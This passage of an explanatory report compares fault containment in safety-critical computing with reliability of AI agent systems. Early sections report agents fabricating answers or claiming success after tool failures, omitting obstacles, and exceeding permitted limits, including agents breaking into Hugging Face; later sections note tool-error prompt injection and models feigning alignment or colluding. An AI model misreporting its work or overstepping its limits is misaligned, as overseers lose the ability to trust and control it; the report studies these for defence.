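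Kaynar and colleagues then kept everything the same except what the faulty tool returned. The agents gave false answers after 35% of misleading partial results and 16% of explicit denials. They rarely invented answers after many attempts. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times gave a false answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once. Most had accepted bad data when it first arrived.

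*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar pattern with six other model configurations. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91% of trials, and a plausible but wrong value in 59%. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the experiment had introduced none, so 59% overstates how often they actually noticed the wrong value.

It is unclear whether more reasoning helps a component handle failure. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, false answers rose from 17% to 26%. But in Kraishan's study, reasoning models noticed faults nine percentage points less often than closely related models without extended reasoning, though they changed their plans more often and recovered equally well. Both results could be right, because Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked, while Kraishan compared different models.

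### Honest reports after a visible failure

Agents may also misreport a failure that is plainly visible to them. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2026) gave six models a user's request and a record of a tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program, and asked them only to write the final reply. In 23% of replies, the models claimed without evidence that something had succeeded.

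An instruction not to make unsupported claims reduced the rate of false claims to 9%. Requiring every reply to have four fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action, reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful replies rose from 75% to 99%, so the models were not just refusing to help. However, the false claims came mostly in response to requests that forced a choice or asked the model to conceal the failure, and the three main models made almost none in response to neutral requests. The tool had failed in every task, so the study can't show whether the four fields would make an agent too cautious about work that succeeded.

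A reply can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the retailer asks an agent to check a machine's warranty and any safety recalls, and the recall page won't load. If the agent reports only that the warranty covers the repair, the report is true, but the retailer will assume that the agent also checked the recalls. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, in two tests, these models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

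Such instructions work only for problems that the agent has noticed. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, asking the agent to be honest reduced false answers from 15% to 6% when it was denied a permission, but when it received partial data, the rate was 40% with the request and 38% without it. Adding a second model to monitor the agent, and ordinary code to check whether the figures in its answers appeared in the tools' output, reduced false answers from 17% to 11% overall. This was much less effective against partial data, where the rate fell only to 32%. These checks can miss such errors because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the data that the agent received.

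Another danger is that an agent will try to get around a barrier. OpenAI built a test based on an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model exceeds its permitted limits when a task is very hard or impossible. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded them in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Agents need an acceptable way to report that they can't finish a task, and they need to use it.

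### What an error message must contain

The right next step depends on the kind of error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, where the agent should repeat the call; fixable errors, where it should correct the call; and unrecoverable errors, where it should stop and tell the user. Other errors are ambiguous. Models often choose badly when they have only the tool's own error text. After a temporary error, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

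Woo and colleagues then added a layer that guesses the kind of error from its wording and gives the agent a note describing the failure and the right response. In a small coding test where a service refused access, two models with the layer reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, they reported the problem in seven runs and made up a result in five. On a larger set of tasks with explicit errors, the layer raised the success rate by 14 percentage points for smaller models and by 10.5 for larger ones.

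The layer's guesses were its weak point. It gave correct guidance for only 30% of the explicit errors in those tasks, wrong guidance for 4% and none for the rest. Another program, which was given the exact kind of each fault, did 17 to 19 points better. That program also presented its guidance differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a failed component should itself report the kind of error.

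Current standards don't ensure that a component reports enough about its failure for the rest of the system to respond properly. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, failure results have no standard fields for the cause, what needs repair, when to try again or whether repeating the call is safe, according to *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026). *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found uninformative messages and unhandled exceptions among the bugs in real MCP programs.

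Whether a call is safe to repeat matters most when the call changes something. If the retailer's booking agent sends a £90 charge to a payment service and gets no response, the charge may or may not have gone through, and a second attempt could charge the customer twice. A useful message from the payment tool would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Example | What the booking agent can do with it |
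|---|---|---|
| Status, kept separate from data | Failed | Avoid reading the message as a result |
| Attempted action | Charge £90 for booking 512 | Match the failure to the request |
| Kind and cause | Temporary; payment service timed out | Choose between retrying, correcting and stopping |
| Effects so far | Unknown; the charge may have gone through | Look up the payment before promising anything |
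| Conditions for a retry | After 30 seconds, with the same booking number | Avoid a second charge, if the service ignores duplicates |
| Usable results | Engineer's free times, read at 10:15 | Offer the customer a provisional appointment |
| Who can fix it | Payments team | Pass the case to the right people |

Ordinary code should fill in as many of these fields as it can, because a language model may omit or embellish them. The receiver should also treat any text from outside the system as information rather than instructions. Woo and colleagues warn that their layer repeats a tool's error text as a user message, which a malicious tool could use to give the agent instructions.

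Successful replies need some of the same information as error messages, because a tool that returns only half a table usually doesn't report an error. If the reply included the number of rows that matched and the number returned, a line of code could compare them before an agent added up the revenue in the table.

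## How do safety-critical computers contain faults?

A component can report a failure only if it is still running and has detected the fault. Designers of aircraft, cars and medical machines can't count on either, so they surround components with limits that hold no matter how the component behaves. Each kind of limit contains only some faults.

### Fixed memory and fixed time

Older airliners had separate computers for the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) and other functions. These functions shared so little that a fault in one rarely spread to another. According to *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a large airliner's major functions could need as many as 50 processors. Newer aircraft run several functions on one computer. This saves weight, power and maintenance, but a faulty function could overwrite another's memory or monopolise the processor.

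Partitioning keeps a fault in one function from spreading to others by giving each function its own guaranteed memory and processor time. Under Rushby's standard, software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another, except through intended messages. Engineers can then test a function while the other partitions are empty and expect it to run the same way when they are full.

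A hardware unit checks every memory access against a table of the addresses that the running partition may use. Only the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, can change the table. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to the lack of this protection, which let a keyboard buffer overflow into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Shared devices need protection too. On the Clementine spacecraft, a software fault sent garbage to a device, which treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters. A separate partition should therefore own each shared device and check the commands sent to that device.

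For time, many aircraft follow ARINC 653, a standard for the interface between applications and the operating system. It runs partitions on a fixed schedule that repeats indefinitely. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three programs and a schedule that repeats every 30 milliseconds, the shortest time that is a multiple of all three periods. This is one arrangement that works:

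| Program | Needs | Time slots in each 30 ms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 ms every 5 ms | 0–1, 6–7, 10–11, 16–17, 20–21, 26–27 |
| B | 2 ms every 6 ms | 1–3, 7–9, 14–16, 18–20, 24–26 |
| C | 3 ms every 10 ms | 3–6, 11–14, 21–24 |

Suppose B enters an endless loop at 8 ms. A timer interrupts it at 9 ms and returns control to the kernel, so A starts at 10 ms and C at 11 ms as usual. B loses its own slots until the kernel restarts it. Without the timer, B would keep the processor and A would miss its next deadline, at 15 ms.

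This predictability makes the system less flexible. The schedule leaves the processor idle for 5 ms in every 30, but if C once needs 3.5 ms, the kernel still cuts it off after 3 ms. If A reads its inputs only at the start of a slot, an event that happens just afterwards can wait almost 6 ms. Engineers therefore need to know the longest time each program can take and reserve that much, even if it usually finishes sooner.

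Fault containment also depends on the details of the implementation. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) explains that several commercial systems fix memory allocation when engineers build the software, while many others determine it as the system runs, so some errors can appear only then. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, quotes a warning that compliance with ARINC 653 does not guarantee robust partitioning.

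Partitioning also can't stop one function from sending another a wrong value through a permitted channel. Limiting how long the value remains valid can help. In Rushby's example, oil temperature changes by at most 1% of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, so the sender marks each reading as valid for 500 milliseconds. The retailer's note about the washing machine warranty had no expiry time.

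Functions can disturb one another through the aircraft itself. On some airliners, the autothrottle's changes to speed constantly upset the autopilot's control of the flight path, and the autopilot upset the speed in turn. Separate partitions would not help, because the two functions need better coordination.

### A kernel with a proof

A separation kernel is a small kernel designed mainly to keep programs in separate partitions that can communicate only with permission. All the partitions depend on the kernel, so a bug there could remove the barriers between them. The best-known kernel that can do this job is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of verified code.

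The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a chain of computer-checked proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel. The central proof, completed in 2009, shows that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes. For some processors, another proof extends this result to the machine code they run. Further proofs show that one program can't change another's data, take its resources or obtain its confidential information without authorisation.

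The design makes some of these properties easier to prove. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the kernel has no pool of memory to hand out. A program that asks the kernel to create something must supply the memory from its own allotment, so it can't use up other programs' memory. A newer version also limits processor time. For example, it can allow a network driver 2 microseconds in every 10, so the driver can interrupt more important work often enough to catch incoming data but never use more than 20% of the processor. When one program asks another for a service, the kernel can count the time against the limit of the program that asked. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, engineers have completed the correctness proof for this version on RISC-V processors.

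Nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009, although use and testing have revealed defects in every category of its unverified code. Release 17.0.0 fixed several flaws outside the scope of the proofs, including some that Anthropic had reported.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must work correctly, and so must a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Any device that writes directly to memory must also behave properly. The proof of secrecy doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

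The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, and the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 1,000 agents suggests that labour will be a smaller obstacle in future, but someone still has to specify what the software should do. A correct kernel also doesn't make the programs running on it correct. In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that the whole system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proven.

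### Freedom from interference in cars

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, sets a similar requirement called freedom from interference, which means that no failure in one element can cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. Engineers have to consider three routes by which a failure could spread in software: memory, execution time and the exchange of information.

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how badly a hazard could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could control it. If a music player and the brakes share a processor without freedom from interference, meaning a fault in the music player could make the brakes fail, engineers must develop the music player to the brakes' level.

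Under ISO 26262, elements that are free from interference count as independent only if they are also free of common-cause failures. Two copies of the same brake program in separate partitions may be unable to interfere with each other, but both will fail on an input that the program handles wrongly.

### Watchdogs and paired computers

A partition stops a fault from spreading, but the computer also needs a way to detect the fault. One way is a watchdog timer, which counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. A working program resets the count regularly, so a crashed program soon triggers a restart.

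Engineers have to choose carefully which code resets a watchdog timer. Rushby describes a design fault on the Magellan spacecraft that trapped a program in a loop that did nothing but reset the watchdog, so other components had to restart the computer. A better arrangement resets the timer only after every essential task has made progress. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, but none of these measures detects a wrong answer that arrives on time.

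A safety-critical system can contain a fault by comparing the outputs of two computers. Both calculate the same command from the same or similar inputs, and the pair disconnects itself if the results differ by more than a set amount for more than a set time. This tolerance is necessary because the two may read their sensors at slightly different moments. If it is too small, healthy pairs will disconnect, and if it is too large, a dangerous error can get through.

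When the two computers in a pair disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so both are disconnected. If each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the pair disconnects about once in 5,000 hours, twice as often as a single computer would fail. Designers therefore provide a second pair to take over. A random hardware fault very rarely causes a pair to send a wrong command. If all four computers run the same faulty program, however, both computers in each pair will produce the same wrong command, and the comparison won't detect it.

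### Handing control to a simpler program

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, can contain faults in a program that nobody has been able to verify. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover, so it needs no information about how the complex one might fail.

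The switching module evaluates every state the system could reach before the next check, whatever the complex controller commands. If the simple controller could keep the system safe starting from each of those states, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle and the simple controller's only action is to brake. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *b* the deceleration when braking, *a* the greatest possible acceleration and *T* the time between checks. The complex controller may stay in charge only if

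*d* − *vT* − *aT*²/2 ≥ (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

The left side is the distance remaining at the next check if the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can. The right side is the distance the car would then need to stop.

The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s when braking at 5 m/s². But it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during the half second between checks, so the simple controller has to take over if the obstacle is less than about 54 metres away. If the module used 40 metres as its limit, it would leave the complex controller in charge at 50 metres. Half a second later, the car could be 39.75 metres from the obstacle and need 44.1 metres to stop. The module would detect the danger too late for any controller to prevent the crash.

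The extra 14 metres reduce performance somewhat, because the simple controller will sometimes take over from a complex one that was about to brake anyway. The rule also relies on a correct model of the car. On ice, *b* might be 1 m/s², and the stopping distance from 20 m/s would be 200 metres. The decision module and simple controller also need correct sensor data and protection from the complex controller, so Simplex depends on partitioning or separate hardware.

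Simplex also needs a safe action that is simple enough to verify. In the Cruise accident, pulling over was the dangerous action because the car had misjudged the collision.

### Three, four or five flight computers

Three computers can outvote a faulty member and carry on, which a pair can't do. Flight computers usually produce slightly different numbers, so a voter may take the middle value instead of looking for an exact match. If three computers command a surface to move 4.9, 5.0 and 30 degrees, the middle value is 5.0, and the faulty command has hardly any effect.

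The number of redundant computers depends on what a failure would do. Rushby's typical figures are at least four computers for primary flight control, three for an autopilot that can land the aircraft, two for flight management and one for the autothrottle. Extra computers protect against broken hardware, but identical ones can all shut down because of the same design error, as happened on Ariane 5. Some designers therefore make the computers dissimilar.

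The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three separate lanes. The lanes use different makes of processor, and three different compilers translate the program for them. This protects against a design fault in one processor or a bug in one compiler, but not against a mistake in the program itself, because all the lanes start from the same source code. Pilots can also bypass the flight computers and control the surfaces through simpler electronics.

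Airbus went further in varying the software on the A320, which entered service in 1988. Two types of computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors, can control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors them. The two channels run different programs, so there are four programs across the two types. If the channels of one computer disagree, that computer disengages and another takes over. The pilots also have a mechanical connection to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser.

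The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the primary flight software and the fifth ran a backup program that another company had written. The backup could do less, and it took over only if the crew pressed a button. No crew ever needed to do so in flight.

The backup did, however, delay the Shuttle's first launch. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned lift-off, the backup computer couldn't synchronise with the other four. A small timing error in the primary software, which had a 1 in 67 chance of occurring when the computers started up, had made its data arrive at the wrong time for the backup. NASA launched two days later. Neither program would have had this problem alone, so the redundancy that protected the Shuttle had also added a way for the system to fail.

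Nobody has measured how much safety these differences add. Knight and Leveson's experiment and its repetition with coding agents show that separately written programs can share mistakes, so the argument for dissimilar software is only that it should reduce shared failures.

### Finding the faults in advance

All these mechanisms depend on engineers anticipating what could go wrong. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the components one at a time, list the ways each could fail, and trace the effects on the whole system. For example, a pressure sensor might stop sending readings, stick at one value or drift, and each failure needs a different defence. The method covers single failures thoroughly but tends to miss combinations of them.

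Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backward to its possible causes. An AND gate in the tree means that all the causes below it are necessary, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Suppose a vehicle loses its brakes if two circuits both fail, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour. If they fail independently, the AND gate gives a probability of 1 in 100 million per hour. But if both circuits depend on a valve that fails once in a million hours, an OR gate adds that probability, and the valve accounts for about 99% of the total. Omitting the valve from the tree would therefore understate the probability of brake failure by a factor of about 100.

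### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows the danger of leaving software out of a safety analysis. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer's 1983 fault tree excluded software errors. The manufacturer gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

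The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a much stronger electron beam and different equipment in its path. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e". One part of the program used the new entry to position the equipment. Another part had already read the old entry and missed the change during the eight seconds or so it took to set the magnets. The program didn't check whether the two settings matched. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

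The display showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The operator was used to minor interruptions and pressed the key to continue. The patient died five months later. In April the same fault gave a second patient at the clinic an overdose, and he died three weeks later.

An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug as the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner report that students at the University of Chicago often triggered the bug by editing their entries in unusual ways, but it only blew fuses. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that stopped the beam whatever the computer did. The designers of the Therac-25 left out some of these protections and relied on software instead.

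An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless certain conditions hold. If it runs in the program it guards, one bug can cause the dangerous action and disable the protection. The overdose of January 1987 had a different cause, a fault in a software check of the equipment's position. The program skipped the check whenever a counter was zero, which occurred on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a key when it was zero.

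Separate hardware would have helped in both cases. After one of the earlier accidents, the manufacturer modified the Therac-25 and claimed that its safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but the overdoses continued. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each bug did not make the machine safe, because there would always be another. The final changes included hardware safeguards. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) warns that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have, which can make safety depend on software again.

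### Starting from unsafe commands

Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, not coding mistakes. In such cases every component may do what its specification asks, so a list of broken components won't reveal the danger. Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls each process. Analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the Therac-25's command to turn on the beam, the answers might include these:

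| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The patient misses part of the treatment |
| It is given when it is dangerous | The equipment is in the wrong position |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The beam starts before an edit takes effect |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The beam continues after the full dose |

Next they look for the reasons, including delays and misunderstandings between components that all work. This produces requirements, such as a rule that the beam can't start until a separate sensor confirms the equipment's position. STPA could also have led a driverless car's designers to ask when pulling over is dangerous, although the case of a person trapped underneath is easier to think of after it has happened.

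STPA gives no probability of an accident. Leveson doesn't consider this a weakness, since calculated risks often omit whatever is hard to quantify. As an alternative, Leveson cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and no predicted probabilities. Before the programme, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years, but in the programme's first 54 years it lost none that the programme had certified. Submarines and their use also changed over that period, so the record supports the programme but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its rules on evidence.

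### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want each type of failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new aircraft to have no more than one serious accident caused by their systems per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 types of potentially catastrophic failure and divided the allowance equally among them.

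*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that testing can't establish failure rates this low. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict. On average, one copy would take 1.14 million years to fail, and the first failure among 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

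Testing is not a practical way to show that a system meets even the less strict target. If the failure rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). For 95% confidence that *λ* is below one in a billion, this chance must be at most 0.05 when *λ* is one in a billion, which requires about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and any change to the program might mean starting again.

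Testers can also remove bugs as tests reveal them and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the strict target. Because bugs become harder to find as the program improves, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

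Voting doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, each of the three pairs will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none, and engineers who assume independence will think the system about 300 times more reliable than it is. Knight and Leveson showed by experiment that unreliable programs fail together, but very reliable programs fail too rarely for an experiment to rule this out.

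The argument is weaker for systems that rarely have to act. In theory, if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each response in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up the testing this way. Years of service across a large fleet also provide evidence, but only after people have relied on the system.

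Engineers assign critical software an integrity level, which determines how much they must do to show that it is sound. Aviation guidelines use levels A to E, with Level A for software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe. At Level A, tests must show, among other things, that every condition in a decision can affect the decision's outcome. These requirements make serious mistakes less likely, but meeting them doesn't demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion hours.

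### What these practices presuppose

The practices work best when engineers can write down what the software should do. The seL4 proof compares code with a specification, and a voter needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. Simplex needs a definition of the states from which recovery is possible. If the specification is wrong, all three can enforce the wrong behaviour.

Engineers also need to know how components can fail. A watchdog guards against a program stopping, and a pair of computers guards against one computer giving a different answer from the other. FMEA can trace only the failures that engineers list. Simplex requires less knowledge of the complex controller's faults, but it requires detailed knowledge of the physical system.

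Safety-critical functions are usually narrow. A program that controls a wing surface has a limited range of inputs, and engineers can estimate its longest running time, so it fits in a fixed time slot. A program with an open-ended task might need any amount of time or memory.

Safety-critical software has to change slowly enough for safety checks to keep up. Rushby explains in *Modular Certification* (2001) that regulators certify an aircraft as a whole and have no established basis for certifying its software components separately. An engineer who replaces a component may therefore have to show that the new one is safe in that particular aircraft, even if it already works in another.

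## Do these practices work when components are learned models?

The most direct test so far is Paul and Nandy's *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026). They collected reports of 150 incidents in working AI systems, then planted similar faults in a system of their own and measured how well five defences contained them. The public records of 12 open-source projects supplied 97 of the reports, and companies supplied the other 53. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted the engineers on call.

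Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five groups:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented content when the passages are poor |
| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries or deadlock |
| Integration | 24 | Data that changes type between components |

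About half of the incidents (51%) were silent degradation. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to detect these, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

In one incident, after engineers rebuilt a retrieval system's index, about 40% of the passages it returned were irrelevant. The system compares texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the rebuild had changed how it scaled those numbers. The language model still wrote fluent answers from the passages, and every health check passed. The system's F1 score, a measure of answer quality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.59, but nobody noticed for 11 days.

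In a separate incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's index with a new embedding model, while users' questions still went through the old one. The average similarity between questions and passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever kept returning the usual number of passages. After nine days a user complained and engineers investigated.

A watchdog timer or a memory partition would have detected neither fault, because every component ran on time and within its limits. If the index and the question embeddings had each been labeled with the name of the model that produced them, a line of code could have prevented the second fault by blocking the comparison when the names differed.

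### Five defences on a test system

Paul and Nandy's test system had the same six kinds of component as the retailer's assistant. They planted one fault for each of the 23 failure modes and ran each case 100 times with and without each defence.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a component that keeps failing. In the test, it stopped calls after five failures in 30 seconds, and for the next 30 seconds callers immediately received a prepared fallback. In one of the real incidents, a tool returned a malformed response, and an agent retried all weekend at a cost of $2,400. A breaker would have interrupted the loop after the fifth failure.

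Separate resource pools partition a system by giving each AI component its own memory, connections and share of the rate limit. A typed interface specifies the exact form of each message and rejects messages that don't match. Quality gates and semantic validators check content. One gate required the retrieved passages to have an average similarity to the question of at least 0.62, and another compared the finished answer with the passages. Validators checked, for example, whether a tool returned a plausible value.

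| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Components reached by a fault fell from 3.8 to 0.4 | Under 2 ms, plus 30 seconds of fallback replies after opening |
| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 ms per request (median) |
| Separate resource pools | Share of requests affected fell from 78% to 28% | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validators | Caught 81% of well-formed but wrong outputs | 80–150 ms |
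| Typed interfaces | Prevented 92% of integration failures | 5–15 ms per handoff |

With six handoffs, these checks would add roughly a quarter to a third of a second to each request, which most customers would accept. If that is too slow, Paul and Nandy suggest running the gates in the background and reserving immediate checks for high-stakes outputs. A background gate can alert an engineer, but only after the customer has received the bad reply.

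Systems with at least three defences recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this baseline is weak because many teams already use retries with backoff. The test was also very different from real incidents, where engineers often needed days, not minutes, just to notice a silent fault. The paper reports that no single defence addresses more than 40% of failure modes, but Paul and Nandy's slides give 40% as the largest cut in recovery time from one defence, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

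The other percentages also need caution because they come from one test system, and the company incidents come from only a few organisations. The planted faults represent the same failure modes the defences were meant to address, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar faults. The figure for typed interfaces looks high even for familiar faults. Five of the 24 real integration incidents were exhausted rate limits, which a check on the form of a message can't prevent, so typed interfaces could have prevented at most 79% of them.

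Still, the results make a good case for breakers, resource pools and typed interfaces, because these rely mainly on things ordinary code can measure, such as time, memory and data types. The case for gates and validators is weaker, since they have to judge content.

### What a breaker has to count

In ordinary software, a circuit breaker counts error codes and timeouts. AI components usually return a success code even when they fail, so Paul and Nandy conclude that the breaker must also monitor the quality of the content. But quality scores are estimates, so a limit that works for error codes may not work for them.

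Suppose the retailer's assistant sends ten replies a second and its quality check wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. The check then records about six failures every 30 seconds, so a breaker with a limit of five will usually open within a minute, although nothing is wrong. If the assistant sends only one reply a minute, the same breaker will never open, even if every reply is bad.

A better rule would open the breaker when the check rejects more than 10% of the last 200 replies. The false rejections would almost never reach that level. A fault that spoiled 30% of replies would open the breaker in under 20 seconds at the higher traffic, but would take an hour or more at one reply a minute.

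The gate on passages has a similar weakness. Its threshold of 0.62 lies between 0.78 and 0.41, so it would have caught the nine-day fault, but it might have missed the 11-day one. If the relevant passages had an average similarity of 0.78 and the irrelevant 40% averaged 0.45, the overall average would be 0.65, and the gate would let them through. Counting the passages below the threshold would work better in this example. Neither rule would stop the launderette page, which was similar to the customer's question but applied to other customers.

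The fallback also has to work without the faulty component's core. If the breaker on the retailer's reply writer opens and the fallback is another prompt to the same language model, customers may get the same wrong answer in different words. A fixed message and a transfer to a person would avoid this.

### Models that check and repair

A language model that checks finished answers against the retrieved passages may miss the reply writer's mistakes if both run on the same weights. Even a perfect check would approve an answer that faithfully repeats a wrong passage, and the claim-tracing layer of Xie and colleagues has the same limit.

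Some engineers want models to repair faults as well. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by Boris Tane to make AI agents the first to respond when a system fails. The agents would investigate, fix what they could and call a person only for something new. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. In a complex failure, however, the agents might try a repair without calling anyone and make things worse. The engineers who step in would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

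Hochstein predicts this but doesn't cite a case in which it has happened. Still, a watchdog timer can only restart a computer, whereas an agent needs broad permissions to repair a system, and its actions are hard to predict. An operator could limit the risk by letting agents make only reversible changes, such as restoring an earlier version, and by having ordinary code revoke their access and call a person after two failed attempts.

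### Do alignment techniques fail independently?

Developers also rely on layers of protection inside the model. They increasingly combine several alignment techniques, which train or design a model to behave as people intend, in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much the benefit of combining techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they always fail together. As with redundant pumps, even an unlikely shared cause can remove nearly all the benefit. If a condition that defeats all ten has a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that all ten fail is at least 5%.

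Dung and Mai examined seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback, which comes from human raters in RLHF, another AI in RLAIF, and a weaker supervisor in weak-to-strong generalisation. In debate, two AIs argue and a human judge picks the winner. Representation engineering alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. For each technique, they judged which of seven conditions might make it fail.

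| Condition | Techniques it may defeat, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

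The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit current training methods, but they share five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering share only the last one, so Dung and Mai recommend studying whether developers can combine them. They also argue that a less reliable technique is sometimes the better addition. Suppose the first technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique also fails 10% of the time, and half of the first technique's failures coincide with failures of the second, both fail together 5% of the time. If the second technique instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, both fail together only 2% of the time.

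The analysis rests on judgement, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a failure condition may not fail at the same time, because the condition only gives each a non-negligible chance of failing. The study is therefore a good reason not to assume that techniques fail independently, but it can't provide the correlation an operator would need to calculate the risk of joint failure. It also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards around a model, which may fail for different reasons.

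### Filters around learned controllers

The Simplex approach carries over well to aircraft and vehicles with learned controllers. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the verified backup only has to keep or restore safety, not do everything the learned controller does.

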